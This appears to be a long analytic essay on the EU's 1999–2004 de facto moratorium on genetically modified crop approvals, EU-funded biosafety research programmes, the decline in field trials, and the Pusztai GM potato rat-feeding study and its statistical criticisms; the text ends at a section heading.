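# Safety research on genetically modified crops during the EU halt on approvals, 1999–2004, and what it changed

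## How EU approvals of genetically modified crops stopped and restarted, 1990–2004

Between 1998 and May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops. This halt is known as the de facto moratorium because no law forbade approvals. Companies still applied and scientific committees assessed their applications, but the applications then stalled. In the same years the European Commission, the EU's executive, and several national governments funded large programmes of biosafety research, which studies whether GM organisms harm health or the environment. Whether that research changed anything depends partly on what had stopped, who had stopped it, and what terms they set for restarting it.

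### The crops and their two traits

*Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1990) defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as any organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination. For a crop, this usually means that a laboratory has inserted a piece of DNA, often from an unrelated species, into a plant cell and grown the cell into a plant that passes the new gene on through its seed. The directive excludes mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seed to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants, though this also changes genes.

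Nearly all the crops in dispute were insect-resistant "Bt" crops, herbicide-tolerant crops, or both. A Bt crop carries a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and so makes a protein that kills certain insects when they eat the plant. In maize, the main target is the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel through the stalk. Growers had used the bacterial toxin as a spray for many years, but plants that made it were new. A herbicide-tolerant crop carries a gene that lets it survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate (sold as Roundup) or glufosinate, so the farmer can spray the whole field after the crop has come up and kill only the weeds.

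One plant can have both traits. The maize line Bt11, from the Swiss company Novartis (later Syngenta), contains a synthetic copy of a Bt gene and, next to it, a gene copied from another soil bacterium that inactivates glufosinate. Each gene has a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches it on, taken from a plant virus. These details are in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 May 2004* (2004), which ended the moratorium.

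### Approval under Directive 90/220

The directive took effect in October 1991 and set separate rules for experiments and sales. A company or university that wanted to run a field trial applied to the country where it would plant. That country's authority had 90 days to answer. Other governments received a summary and could comment but not vote. The rules for sales were different because a product with consent in one country could be sold in all of them.

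A company that wanted to sell a GM crop sent a dossier to the country where it planned to market the product first. The dossier described the inserted DNA, the results of field trials, possible effects on other organisms, and plans for monitoring and labelling. Within 90 days, the national authority either rejected the application or passed it to the Commission with a favourable opinion. The Commission forwarded it to every other member state, and each had 60 days to object, giving reasons. If none objected, the first country gave its written consent, which completed the approval. Only three of the eighteen approvals listed in the European Commission's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004) were granted this way, all of them for carnations.

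Once a government objected, the decision moved to Brussels. The Commission first asked a committee of independent scientists for an opinion, although this step became obligatory only under a later directive, according to a European Commission fact sheet (2002). If the opinion was favourable, the Commission put a draft decision to a regulatory committee of member states' representatives, who voted by qualified majority. Larger countries had more votes; in the Union of fifteen, according to ITCILO's *Glossary*, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had 10 each and Luxembourg had 2, and a proposal needed 62 of the 87. A draft that fell short went to the Council, where ministers voted by the same rule. If the ministers did not act within three months, the Commission had to adopt its draft. The country that had first received the application then issued the written consent.

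The rules therefore favoured approval. Twenty-six votes were enough to deny a draft its majority, but a deadlock only started the three-month period, after which the crop was supposed to be approved. Under these rules a minority of governments could delay a crop but not block it, yet during the moratorium a minority did block approvals.

### How approvals stopped

On 3 April 1996 the Commission cleared Monsanto's glyphosate-tolerant soybean for import and processing. That year's American soybean harvest was the first to contain GM soy, at about 2 per cent, and European retailers wanted exporters to keep it separate. The approval came at a bad time. After years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government had announced two weeks earlier that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) had probably passed from cattle to people.

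BSE gave people a reason to doubt officials who told them a food was safe, although the disease is unrelated to genetic modification. A press report carried by IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy, attributed the halt in GM approvals to public concern following BSE and the contamination of Belgian food with dioxin. This is a journalist's interpretation, and it doesn't establish how much of the distrust came from BSE. But it fits what ministers wrote in 1999, when they gave the need to restore public confidence as a reason for acting. The EU's response to BSE had also included a system for tracing beef, and several governments later demanded tracing for GM crops.

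Governments began to resist openly in early 1997. Under Article 16 of the directive, a member state with "justifiable reasons" to consider an approved product a risk could ban it provisionally on its own territory. The Commission approved Bt-176, an insect-resistant maize from Ciba-Geigy, on 23 January 1997. Austria banned it on 14 February and Luxembourg on 17 March. By July 2001 six countries had used this safeguard clause nine times: Austria three times, France twice, and Germany, Greece, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom once each. In every case the EU's scientific committee examined the government's evidence and found nothing new to justify overturning the approval. The governments kept their bans anyway. The Commission could have opened legal proceedings against them but never did, as Wüger (2006) notes in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*.

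Approvals continued for about twenty months after Austria's ban. On 22 April 1998 the Commission cleared an oilseed rape and three maize lines, T25, MON 810 and Bt11. It cleared the rape and Bt11 only for import and processing. The last approvals before the halt came on 20 October 1998, when two more carnations received national consent, one with a longer vase life and one with altered colour.

Eight months later, on 24 and 25 June 1999, environment ministers met in Luxembourg to revise the directive. By then newspapers had also reported two experiments, Arpad Pusztai's on rats fed GM potatoes and a laboratory test of Bt maize pollen on monarch caterpillars. France and Greece wanted a formal moratorium. The other ministers did not agree to one, according to European Voice (1999), and edie's *EU: Environment Ministers Freeze GMO authorisations* cited people close to the Council as saying that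 an official moratorium was not legally possible. The ministers agreed on stricter approval rules, which still needed the European Parliament's approval, and most of them also signed one of two declarations.

Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg signed the blunter of two declarations. They called on the Commission to propose rules for labelling GMOs and for traceability, the ability to follow a product through every stage of production and sale. Until the EU adopted such rules, the five said, they would take steps to have "any new authorisations for growing and placing on the market suspended". Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden signed the milder declaration. They promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" and said they would not authorise any GMO until it was shown to have "no adverse effect on the environment and human health". News reports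 of the time often leave out Spain, but the full text in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) lists it as a signatory. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration.

The five states that had promised to block approvals together held 30 votes, more than enough to keep any draft below 62. Given the three-month rule, that alone should not have stopped approvals, but applications also stalled at earlier and later stages, which had no deadlines. Governments repeatedly asked applicants for more information, Wüger writes, and when a new directive replaced the old one in October 2002, companies had to update their dossiers and go through assessment again. Some products passed every stage, but the national authority withheld final consent. France did this with two oilseed rapes that the Commission had approved in June 1997; both were still waiting in January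 2004.

The Commission did not force approvals to resume, although it had opposed a general suspension in 1999, according to CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy*. In March 2003 Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, told ministers that the committee responsible for voting on applications would not meet before October. A Canadian government *Chronology* of the dispute records her remark and a Commission spokeswoman's admission in 2002 that the moratorium had no legal basis and was "a political problem". A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, which later heard complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, attributed the halt to acts and omissions by a group of five member states, the Commission, or both, according to a summary on InforMEA. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, also call the halt a political decision by the member states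 to give no more approvals until they had agreed on a more rigorous system.

No one enacted the moratorium, so sources disagree about when it began. Some count from the last approval, which came in April 1998 for food and feed crops and in October 1998 for GM products of any kind. The United States used October 1998 in its complaint. Others count from the public announcement in June 1999. An extract in the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006) shows that the WTO panel chose this date. The panel's closing date, August 2003, is only the month in which the WTO set up the panel. The EU rejected the word "moratorium" and admitted only that approvals had slowed.

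### What the halt covered and what would have ended it

The halt applied to new approvals for putting GMOs on the market, whether for growing or for import. Earlier approvals stayed valid, so traders could still import the soybean approved in 1996, and farmers could plant Bt-176, T25 and MON 810 wherever their government had not banned them. Field trials still needed only the consent of the country where they took place, and laboratory work came under a separate directive.

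Even some new foods reached the market. Under a 1997 regulation on novel foods, a company could sell oil, flour or syrup from a GM plant after a simple notification if the product no longer contained living GMOs and was "substantially equivalent" to the ordinary one. Oil from three more types of GM rapeseed became legal this way in 1999 and 2000, as did oil from two types of GM cotton in December 2002, during the moratorium.

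Scientific assessment also continued. By July 2002 the EU's Scientific Committee on Plants had given opinions on 17 GM plants. It gave an unfavourable opinion on one because the applicant had not properly assessed several uncharacterised genes, including one for resistance to amikacin, an antibiotic important in hospitals. The applicant withdrew. Other crops received favourable opinions during the halt but no decision, including Bt11 maize for cultivation in November 2000 and a potato with altered starch in July 2002. By January 2004 there were 22 applications waiting under the new directive, half of them for import and processing only.

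The applications were not held up by a lack of safety findings, at least by the standard of the EU's own advisers. The five blocking states had not asked for such findings either. They wanted legislation on labelling and traceability, so that shoppers and farmers would know what they were buying and the authorities could withdraw a product if something went wrong. The seven more cautious states did set a condition that sounds scientific, but no finite set of studies could meet it if it was read literally, because they named no experiment that would satisfy it and no size of effect that would count as adverse.

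The list of demands also grew. In October 2001 eight states refused to resume approvals until the labelling and traceability rules were in force. In December 2002, after ministers had agreed on those rules, Denmark said that the moratorium should last until there was a law on environmental liability. A month later nine states wanted no GM seed approved for planting until there was legislation on coexistence, meaning the growing of GM, conventional and organic crops in one region with limited mixing. Wallström predicted that some governments would take every chance to "move the goal posts". This account comes from the Canadian chronology, in which every demand is for a law. Canada was a party to the trade dispute, so its selection of events is unlikely to favour the EU.

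### Bt11 sweet corn

New labelling and traceability rules applied from 18 April 2004. The first product voted on under them was Bt11 again, this time as fresh or canned sweet corn for people to eat. Novartis had applied to the Netherlands in February 1999. The Dutch assessors concluded in May 2000 that the corn was as safe as conventional sweet corn, but other governments objected. In April 2002 the EU's Scientific Committee on Food agreed with the Dutch. The French food safety agency raised further concerns in November 2003, but the Commission found nothing scientifically new in them.

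The member states voted once in committee and once in the Council, and deadlocked both times. Scott's *No lifting of Euro GM ban, yet* reported the committee vote. The Commission's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004), reported the Council vote. The totals in brackets use the voting weights of the time.

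| Vote on Bt11 sweet corn | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 8 December 2003 | Finland, Ireland, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, UK (33) | Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal (29) | Belgium, Germany, Italy (25) |
| Council, 26 April 2004 | Finland, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden, UK (35) | Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal (29) | Belgium, Germany, Spain (23) |

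Neither side came near the required 62 votes. The rules that the five blocking states had demanded in 1999 had been in force for eight days when the Council voted, but Denmark, France, Greece and Luxembourg still voted against. Only Italy had changed its position. Since a labelling law was now in place, the other four states must have been objecting to something else.

This time the Commission used the power that the deadlock gave it, and on 19 May 2004 it authorised the sweet corn for ten years. David Byrne, the commissioner for health and consumer protection, said the issue was consumer choice, not food safety. Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends* quotes Johan Vanhemelrijck, head of the industry association EuropaBio, calling the decision a step forward, "but not really a very big one". Bt11 grain had already been legal to import since 1998, and a separate application to grow the maize in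 Europe was still pending.

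## The EU-funded safety research programmes, 1982–2010

The European Commission had been funding research on the safety of GMOs for 22 years when it authorised Bt11 sweet corn in May 2004. The funding began in 1982, long before the moratorium, with a programme called Biomolecular Engineering, and later came mostly from the Framework Programmes, the EU's multi-year research budgets. The Commission summarised the projects in two volumes, *EC-sponsored research on safety of genetically modified organisms* (2001) and *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010). They describe a programme that was only partly about safety in its later years.

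### Who set the questions and who did the work

The Commission proposed each Framework Programme, and the member states and the European Parliament had to agree to it. Research teams from several countries applied together for a grant under one of its themes. One project, EURICE, tried to protect European rice from a fungal disease. An Italian public research unit led it, with partners at universities and public institutes in Denmark, Britain, France, Germany, Greece and Spain and at one Italian company, Plantechno. The Commission paid only part of the cost of these projects, so its totals are lower than the full cost of the research. They also exclude national governments' own programmes.

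CORDIS's *Biotechnology R&D in the EC* describes risk assessment as a significant part of the Biotechnology Action Programme of 1985–1989. Its scientists studied engineered viruses, GM plants, bacteria that break down pollution and microbes that live on plants, as well as ways to contain them all. No GM crop was on sale in Europe at the time, and the EU had no law on releasing one.

Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, the research commissioner in 2010, wrote that the research began in response to the concerns of policymakers and the public. Marc Van Montagu, a Belgian plant geneticist who introduced the 2010 volume's chapter on the environment, gave another reason why public money was necessary, admitting that plant geneticists like himself had been reluctant to spend time and money evaluating the environmental effects of GM crops. He openly advocated the technology and hoped that robust data would "disarm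 the detractors".

Philippe Busquin, the research commissioner in 2001, wanted something similar from the earlier volume. CORDIS's *Commission presents GMO research projects* quotes him as writing that its primary objective was to demonstrate how the Commission had tackled a lack of knowledge. So the people who commissioned and presented the research hoped it would reassure the public. That is a reason to check what the projects tested before counting them all as evidence of safety, though it doesn't make any single result wrong.

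### Adding up the two volumes

The 2001 volume covers 81 projects from 1985 to 2000, involving over 400 teams and about €70 million of EU money. The European Commission included every project that explicitly targeted GMO safety, plus a few that were mainly about other subjects but relevant to it. The eight chapters cover plants, plant microbes, biological pest control, food, pollution clean-up, research tools, fish and vaccines, and several have little to do with crops.

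The food chapter has twelve projects, which the plant-science blog Biofortified lists with their contract numbers in *15 years 81 projects 400 teams and €70 million all about GMOs* (2010). Five developed or compared ways of assessing the safety of GM food. Three looked at whether genes can pass from GMOs to other microbes, two of them in engineered milk bacteria. Two developed methods for detecting GM ingredients, one studied consumers' attitudes, and one studied opportunities for the food industry.

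The 2010 volume covers 50 projects, which involved over 400 research groups and received some €200 million. Fewer projects shared much more money than in the earlier period, so the average grant rose from less than €0.9 million to about €4 million.

In the same volume, the European Commission put the total since 1982 at more than 130 projects, more than 500 independent research groups and more than €300 million. The project count is too high because it adds the two volumes' totals, 81 and 50, although the five food projects with contract numbers from 1999 appear in both. Together the volumes describe at most 126 different projects. The number of groups is plausible, because many teams will have worked in both periods.

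The two sums, €70 million and €200 million, add up to €270 million, at least €30 million short of the overall total. Part of the difference may have gone to projects between 1982 and 1985, which the 2001 volume does not cover. The rest may have gone to later projects that the Commission left out, since it called the 50 a selection. The gap is wider if both sums include the grants for the five repeated projects. The €300 million is best read as a rough total for research connected with GMO safety.

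### What the fifty later projects were for

The Commission sorted the 50 projects into four chapters: 21 on environmental impacts, 10 on food safety, 9 on biomaterials, biofuels and emerging technologies, and 10 on risk management, policy and communication. These headings are a poor guide to the projects' main aims. For example, the environmental chapter includes NONEMA, which aimed to make potatoes resistant to parasitic worms.

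| Main aim | Projects | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing GMOs for harm, or developing ways to test them | 22 | 44% | Bt crops and non-target insects; gene flow from lettuce and chicory; safety tests for GM food |
| Biofuels, biomaterials, plant-made medicines and breeding tools | 9 | 18% | Poplars for energy; new sources of rubber; vaccines from plants |
| New GM crops and microbes, ways of containing them, and plant science | 8 | 16% | Rice resistant to fungus; wheat that needs less nitrogen |
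| Communication, public opinion and advice on regulation | 7 | 14% | A website on GMOs; a study of what shoppers buy; an opinion survey |
| Detecting and tracing GMOs | 4 | 8% | DNA tests for GM ingredients in food |

Even 44 per cent is generous, because four of the 22 projects are borderline: one on stopping insects from becoming resistant to Bt crops, one on a pollution sensor made from GM bacteria, one on coexistence and one on risk analysis for foods in general. Without them the share is 36 per cent. But some crop development projects also did safety work. The EURICE teams measured gene flow from GM rice to weedy rice, and Geoghegan-Quinn wrote that recent development projects built safety assessment in from the start. These are shares of projects, and the shares of funding may differ.

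In its press release for the volume, carried by WiredGov as *Commission publishes compendium of results of EU-funded research on genetically modified crops*, the Commission described all 50 projects as primarily about safety. That description is too broad, because the projects included work on detection tests. A test for GM maize in flour shows whether the maize is present but doesn't help judge whether it is harmful. Authorities cannot enforce labelling and traceability rules without a way to check for GM ingredients, so this research helped end the moratorium by making the new laws workable.

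### The projects and the moratorium

The research programme began before the moratorium. The Biotechnology Action Programme ended ten years before the ministers' declarations of June 1999. Of the twelve food projects in the 2001 volume, seven have contract numbers from 1996 or earlier. The other five belong to the Fifth Framework Programme, which the EU adopted in December 1998, six months before the declarations.

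| Period | GM approvals | EU-funded biosafety research |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–1989 | No EU law on releasing GMOs | Biomolecular Engineering; Biotechnology Action Programme |
| 1990 to October 1998 | Directive 90/220; eighteen approvals | Seven of the twelve food projects under way or finished |
| October 1998 to May 2004 | None | Fifth Framework Programme adopted; first volume and Round Table in 2001; EURICE and NONEMA from start to finish |
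| After May 2004 | Approvals resume | Later projects; second volume in 2010 |

Some of the 50 later projects began in 2000, although according to the press release they were all launched between 2001 and 2010. NONEMA ran from February 2000 to January 2004, EURICE from March 2000 to February 2003, and a project on GM potatoes in the Andes from November 2000 to October 2003. All three started and ended within the moratorium, but the EU had set the budget for them before the June declarations.

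Most of the findings that Busquin presented in October 2001 came from projects that governments could already have known about when they stopped approvals. The five newest food projects would have had little to report by then if they lasted three or four years like the others. Their final results arrived when ministers were already negotiating the laws that would end the halt.

### The Round Table on GMO safety research

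On 9 October 2001 the Commission published the first volume and opened a Round Table on GMO safety research. SeedQuest's *Launch of a European Round Table on GMO Safety* (2001) reprints the announcement. The Commission invited researchers, consumer organisations, national administrations and industry to discuss research results and propose new questions. It chose Bt maize as the first subject because the EU had approved it early, Spanish farmers were growing it, some governments had banned it and scientists had published extensively on it.

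The Commission said in the announcement that the research had found no new risks beyond the usual uncertainties of plant breeding. It added that this good news "doesn't always reach the public and political debate". At the launch, Busquin blamed politicians and scientists, saying they "like to be at the heart of the news", according to CORDIS's *EU round table dialogue aims to bridge GMO debate 'extremes'*. He also complained of "numerous regulatory demands and moratoria which are out of sync" with the challenges, opportunities and risks of biotechnology.

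Phil Dale, a plant scientist at the John Innes institute in Britain, reported on the workshops. He said the only adverse evidence from millions of hectares of Bt maize was an effect on monarch butterflies, which he thought was easy to remedy. Scientists were still studying what Bt proteins do to soil organisms. The participants had also discussed how long to monitor GM crops after approval and how much mixing of GM and other seed to tolerate. Dale said of seed mixing, "This is not about safety". He thought the purpose of limits was to give consumers a product as close as possible to what they believed they were buying.

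In his complaint, Busquin assumed that governments would relax if people knew the results. Only a week later, in October 2001, governments refused to resume approvals, and Germany's agriculture minister called the Commission's proposal to do so "incomprehensible and groundless". The Round Table could not have changed national policy in a week, so the refusal is a weak test of it. But governments were waiting for laws, which better publicity for safety research would not have supplied.

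The Round Table met again on 18 April 2002. A year later, Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace and the European Environmental Bureau threatened to stay away from a similar forum, the Commission's planned round table on coexistence. Carstens (2003) reported in *Public hostility scaring biotech companies away, warns Busquin* that they objected because the meeting would deal only with scientific and technical matters and industry had too many seats. The groups disputed the Commission's choice of questions, so more data on those questions could not settle the disagreement.

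### The fall in field trials

While the Commission was publicising safety research, companies and institutes were giving up field trials. The moratorium did not cover these trials, which companies must run before they can sell a crop, but few will pay for them if they see no prospect of sales. GMWatch's *RIP GM crops seed companies despair* quotes a manager at the seed company Advanta as saying the firm had gone from forty trial plots in 1996 to one. He said the laboratory work stopped too, because it no longer had field results to draw on.

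The usual measure of field trial activity is the number of notifications, the summaries that national authorities send to the Commission when someone applies to run a trial. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) counts 1,687 notifications between 1991 and early 2002. A notification could cover several sites, and some notified trials never took place. Notifications lasted 2.6 years on average, so the number of trials under way falls later than the number of new notifications.

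Published figures for the fall since 1998 range from 76 to 87 per cent, mainly because they stop in different years:

- The 76 per cent compares 1998 with 2001, when Lheureux and Menrad found only 61 notifications for GM plants. A Commission statement of April 2002, which Times Higher Education's *Destruction of experimental GMO field trials is unacceptable, says Busquin* (2002) reprints, put the number for 2001 at 88 because it also counted other organisms.
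- The 87 per cent compares 254 notifications in 1998 with an estimated 33 in 2002. It comes from a news story in the journal *Nature Biotechnology*, which GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003) reproduces.
- The 80 per cent is a round number with no end year. It appears in a statement by the Fraunhofer Institute, one of the German partners in the Commission's study, under the title CORDIS's *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*.

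The estimate for 2002 was too low. *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008), the European Commission's later review of the same database, gives a count of 56 for that year, which is 78 per cent below 254. The two sets of counts do not match exactly, and the later one peaks at 264 in 1997, but both fall by more than three quarters within about five years.

Some reports then applied these percentages to research in general. In Bionity's *Dramatic fall in EU genetically modified organism research, says report*, the industry association EuropaBio said plant biotechnology research had dropped by 76 per cent. *Putting GM trials back on the table*, a Commission article in Times Higher Education (2003), gave the fall in research projects as around 80 per cent. Neither figure is right, because nobody had counted research projects in 1998 and again later, and the evidence on projects came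 from a survey in which respondents answered a different question.

### Who cancelled projects, and why

Between February and April 2002 the Commission's Joint Research Centre and its German partners surveyed companies, universities and public institutes about their work on GMOs. The Commission published the results in March 2003. Menrad (2004) reports in *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology* that 39 per cent of the 165 respondents had cancelled at least one GMO project in the previous four years. The share was 68 per cent among large companies, 55 per cent among small and medium-sized ones, 25 per cent among university institutes and 22 per cent among public research institutes.

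The press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology contribute to biotech* (2003), said that 61 per cent of the private companies surveyed, or about 37 of 61, had dropped projects. Carrell's *mass exodus of Europe's biotech companies from GM crops* (2003), in *The Independent on Sunday*, reported this as nearly two thirds of the EU's biotech companies, which is more than a sample of 61 can support. The survey also had no comparison group, which matters because companies often drop projects. It counted a firm that ended one project out of ten the same as a firm that closed its laboratory.

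Respondents most often blamed the unclear legal situation, unclear or demanding requirements for safety tests, and low acceptance of GM products among consumers and users. According to Menrad, 16 to 21 per cent of all respondents marked these reasons, and CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reported about 22 per cent for legal uncertainty. The percentages are low because most respondents had not cancelled any projects. If they are shares of all 165 respondents, as Menrad's wording suggests, 26 to 35 organisations gave each reason, which is between two fifths and just over half of the 64 that had cancelled a project.

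The answers do not distinguish the effects of the moratorium from those of public hostility. Ministers had cited public confidence when they acted in 1999, and shoppers' reluctance would have left companies without a market even if approvals had continued. A company that ticked "unclear legal situation" may have meant the moratorium, the directive that was about to change, or both. Public bodies more often cited a lack of funding or doubts about whether the science would work. The *Nature Biotechnology* story presented this as a sign that political hostility had affected grants, but a research institute can run short of money for many reasons.

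Sue Mayer of the campaign group GeneWatch gave Carrell another explanation, that the industry had failed to justify its claims that it could quickly produce crops with better nutrition. Investors were also nervous, and the enterprise commissioner, Erkki Liikanen, said that a collapse in their confidence was hurting almost the whole European biotechnology industry. This may explain some cancelled projects. It is less convincing for field trials, because something specific to Europe was driving them away. Notifications in the United States showed no such fall and reached their highest number, 1,141, in 2002. American companies must notify every year, so only the trends, not the totals, can be compared with Europe's.

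Vandals destroyed a trial of GM oilseed rape at Alost in Belgium shortly before the Round Table's second meeting. National authorities later told the Commission's reviewers that vandalism had ended many trials.

The problems in European plant biotechnology seem to have begun before the moratorium. Menrad cites figures on scientific publications showing that, between 1995–96 and 1999–2000, it was the only field of biotechnology in which the EU's relative specialisation declined significantly. The ministers' declarations came too late to explain most of that change. When approvals resumed, trials recovered only in part. Of the 111 notifications in 2007, about 80 were in the fifteen older member states, less than a third of the 1997 peak. If the moratorium had been the only obstacle, the recovery should have been stronger, though companies that had moved their research abroad had little reason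 to bring it back quickly.

The loss of field trials also affected the evidence on safety, because trials supply a core part of the data that regulators use to assess a crop. Large companies had submitted 65 per cent of the trial notifications up to 2001. Laboratory work depended less on these companies. *Future pipeline of GMOs in the European Union* (Menrad and Menrad, 2003) found that public institutions ran more than 60 per cent of laboratory projects. Busquin warned in 2002 that too little GMO research could hamper Europe's ability to assess risks.

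The crops in the remaining trials changed as well. Oilseed rape fell from 21 per cent of notifications in 1991–2001 to 3 per cent in 2001–2007, and sugar beet from 16 per cent to 1 per cent, while maize rose from 26 to 57 per cent. Researchers considered rape and beet among the crops most prone to gene flow. Outside the British farm-scale trials, scientists probably had fewer GM fields of either crop in which to measure gene flow while the EU was funding research on it.

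## Feeding experiments on animals

The Scottish Office, a department of the British government, funded the best-known feeding experiment with a GM crop, which was not one of the EU's projects. In 1995 it invited proposals for research on the safety of GM crops, chose one of 28, and gave it £1.6 million. Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, coordinated the work and talked about it on television in 1998.

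### Pusztai's potatoes

The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin. Lectins are plant proteins that bind to sugars, and some protect the plant by harming insects that eat it. The lectin in raw kidney beans also damages the gut of mammals, but Pusztai expected the snowdrop lectin to be harmless to them. Pusztai (2002), in *GM Food Safety*, recalled that his group had studied it in rats for six years, at up to 800 times the level expected in the potatoes, and had seen no major health problems. The team's main task was to develop tests for GM food, using these potatoes as a model.

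Rats ate GM potatoes, potatoes of the unmodified parent variety, or parent potatoes with the lectin mixed in. Any effect of the lectin itself should appear in both groups that ate it, so an effect seen only with the GM potatoes would need another cause. The short trials lasted ten days and the long one 110 days. Stanley Ewen, a pathologist at the University of Aberdeen who examined the rats' guts, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (1999) that each group had six rats and a complete experiment had 50 to 55.

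Pusztai recorded his interview for the ITV programme *World in Action* in June 1998, with the Rowett's press officer in the room, and ITV broadcast it in August. He was on screen for 150 seconds. He said his experiments had made him concerned about how companies tested GM food, and he spoke of the public as guinea pigs. He gave no data and did not name the gene.

The Rowett Institute praised Pusztai at first, but its press release of 10 August named the wrong lectin, a poisonous one from the jack bean, which nobody there had tested in a GM potato. On 12 August the director, Philip James, suspended Pusztai, who never returned to the work, and ordered an audit of his data. Pusztai told the committee that the institute had then blamed him for its own mistake.

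According to a February 1999 report by the journalist Alison Goddard, the auditors concluded that the data did not show any effect of the GM potatoes on growth, organs or immunity. Pusztai disagreed. In the ten-day trials, he had found changes in the weights of some organs and a weaker white blood cell response in rats fed GM potatoes. After 110 days, the immune difference was gone. He suggested that natural potato toxins had by then suppressed the response in all the rats. That is possible, but the longest trial still did not confirm the immune effect.

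*The Lancet* published the work in October 1999 as *Effect of diets containing genetically modified potatoes expressing Galanthus nivalis lectin* (Ewen and Pusztai, 1999), which reported only on the gut after ten days. The stomach lining had thickened in rats fed GM potatoes, which Ewen and Pusztai attributed mainly to the lectin. They also found changes in the intestine, including longer crypts, the pits in the gut wall where new cells form. They thought that other parts of the inserted DNA, or the process of inserting it, might have contributed. This was the alarming part, because other GM crops contained some of the same DNA and were made in similar ways.

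### The criticisms and the replies

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had already sent the available data to six anonymous reviewers. The Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999), published in June, concluded that the work was "flawed in many aspects of design, execution and analysis". Its main objections were these:

- The GM potatoes contained almost 20 per cent less protein than the unmodified ones, and nobody had fully analysed how else they differed. In the long trial the rats on GM potatoes received extra protein, which could have caused differences of its own.
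- Too few rats had eaten too many different diets, none of them normal for a rat.
- The scientists had used unsuitable statistical tests, and the significant results formed no clear pattern within or between experiments.
- As far as the reviewers could tell, the people taking the measurements knew which rats had eaten which diet.

A month earlier, the Committee on Toxicity, which advises the British government on toxic chemicals, had also pointed out in its *Statement on studies of potatoes genetically modified to produce Galanthus nivalis lectin* that raw potato starch is itself bad for rats. Harry Kuiper, a Dutch food safety scientist, developed the point in a commentary that *The Lancet* printed beside the paper and GMO Pundit (2005) later excerpted. Rats often develop an enlarged caecum, the pouch at the start of the large intestine, when they eat starch they cannot digest. Kuiper thought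 this probably had little to do with poisoning.

The difference in composition seems the most serious of these problems. Pusztai treated it as a result, correctly arguing that the GM potatoes differed from their parent and his two GM lines from each other, so neither was "substantially equivalent" to the ordinary potato. But this made the feeding trial harder to interpret, because the rats' guts could have been reacting to any of the differences. The lectin gene also may not have caused them. According to the European Commission's 2010 volume, GMOCARE, a later EU project on more than 135 GM plant lines, found that plants regrown from tissue culture without any new gene could also differ markedly from their parents. Pusztai had himself named this kind of variation as one possible explanation.

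Pusztai replied that the Royal Society had never seen his experimental design and had judged him on internal reports not written for publication. He had used the same methods in some forty earlier papers. When the society's president, Aaron Klug, complained that no control group had eaten a low-protein diet, Pusztai answered that all the diets in the *Lancet* paper contained equal protein and energy. If so, Klug's control was unnecessary, though topping up a diet to make it equal also changes what the rats eat. Pusztai said that anyone who wanted to refute him should repeat the experiment. Ewen was more cautious. He had told the committee that with such small groups the results were only "an initial step".

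*The Lancet* published the paper partly because of the controversy. Richard Horton, the journal's editor, sent it to six referees instead of the usual two and asked for three revisions. Times Higher Education reported that two referees opposed publication and the other four approved it to avoid being accused of a cover-up. Pusztai put the number in favour at five. The BBC (1999) reported Horton's argument that after BSE the public distrusted scientists' reassurances and wanted an open debate. According to edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*, he called the data "preliminary and non-generalisable" but thought other scientists should be able to judge them. He also said that publication was "not a vindication" of Pusztai's earlier claims, Radford (1999) reported in *The Guardian*.

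### What six rats can show

The complaint about small groups can be put into numbers. Suppose that researchers compare two groups of n animals. They call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5 per cent of the time. They also want an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference, which is the trial's statistical power. The smallest difference they can expect to find, measured in standard deviations, is then about

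√(2(1.96 + 0.84)² / n)

The standard deviation describes how much individual animals vary, and about two thirds of them normally lie within one standard deviation of the average. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The smallest difference between group averages that can be detected with this power is 1.6 standard deviations with six rats per group and 1.25 with ten. The formula slightly understates this difference for groups this small.

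If healthy rats' livers weigh 10 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 1 gram, a trial with six rats per group would reliably detect a food that changed the average by 1.6 grams. It would miss a half-gram change about six times in seven, and detecting that change reliably would take 63 rats per group. A null result with six rats per group therefore rules out only large effects.

Small groups also make statistically significant results, such as Pusztai's, less reliable. With six rats per group, a difference must be at least 1.1 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true effect is half a standard deviation, any trial that detects it will report more than double its real size. If researchers compare many organs and many diets, some differences will pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance. Pusztai replied that he had found more significant differences in organ weights than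 chance would produce. The Royal Society answered that a poorly fed rat is likely to show changes in many organs at once, so the differences do not count as separate pieces of evidence.

### SAFOTEST and the same lectin in rice

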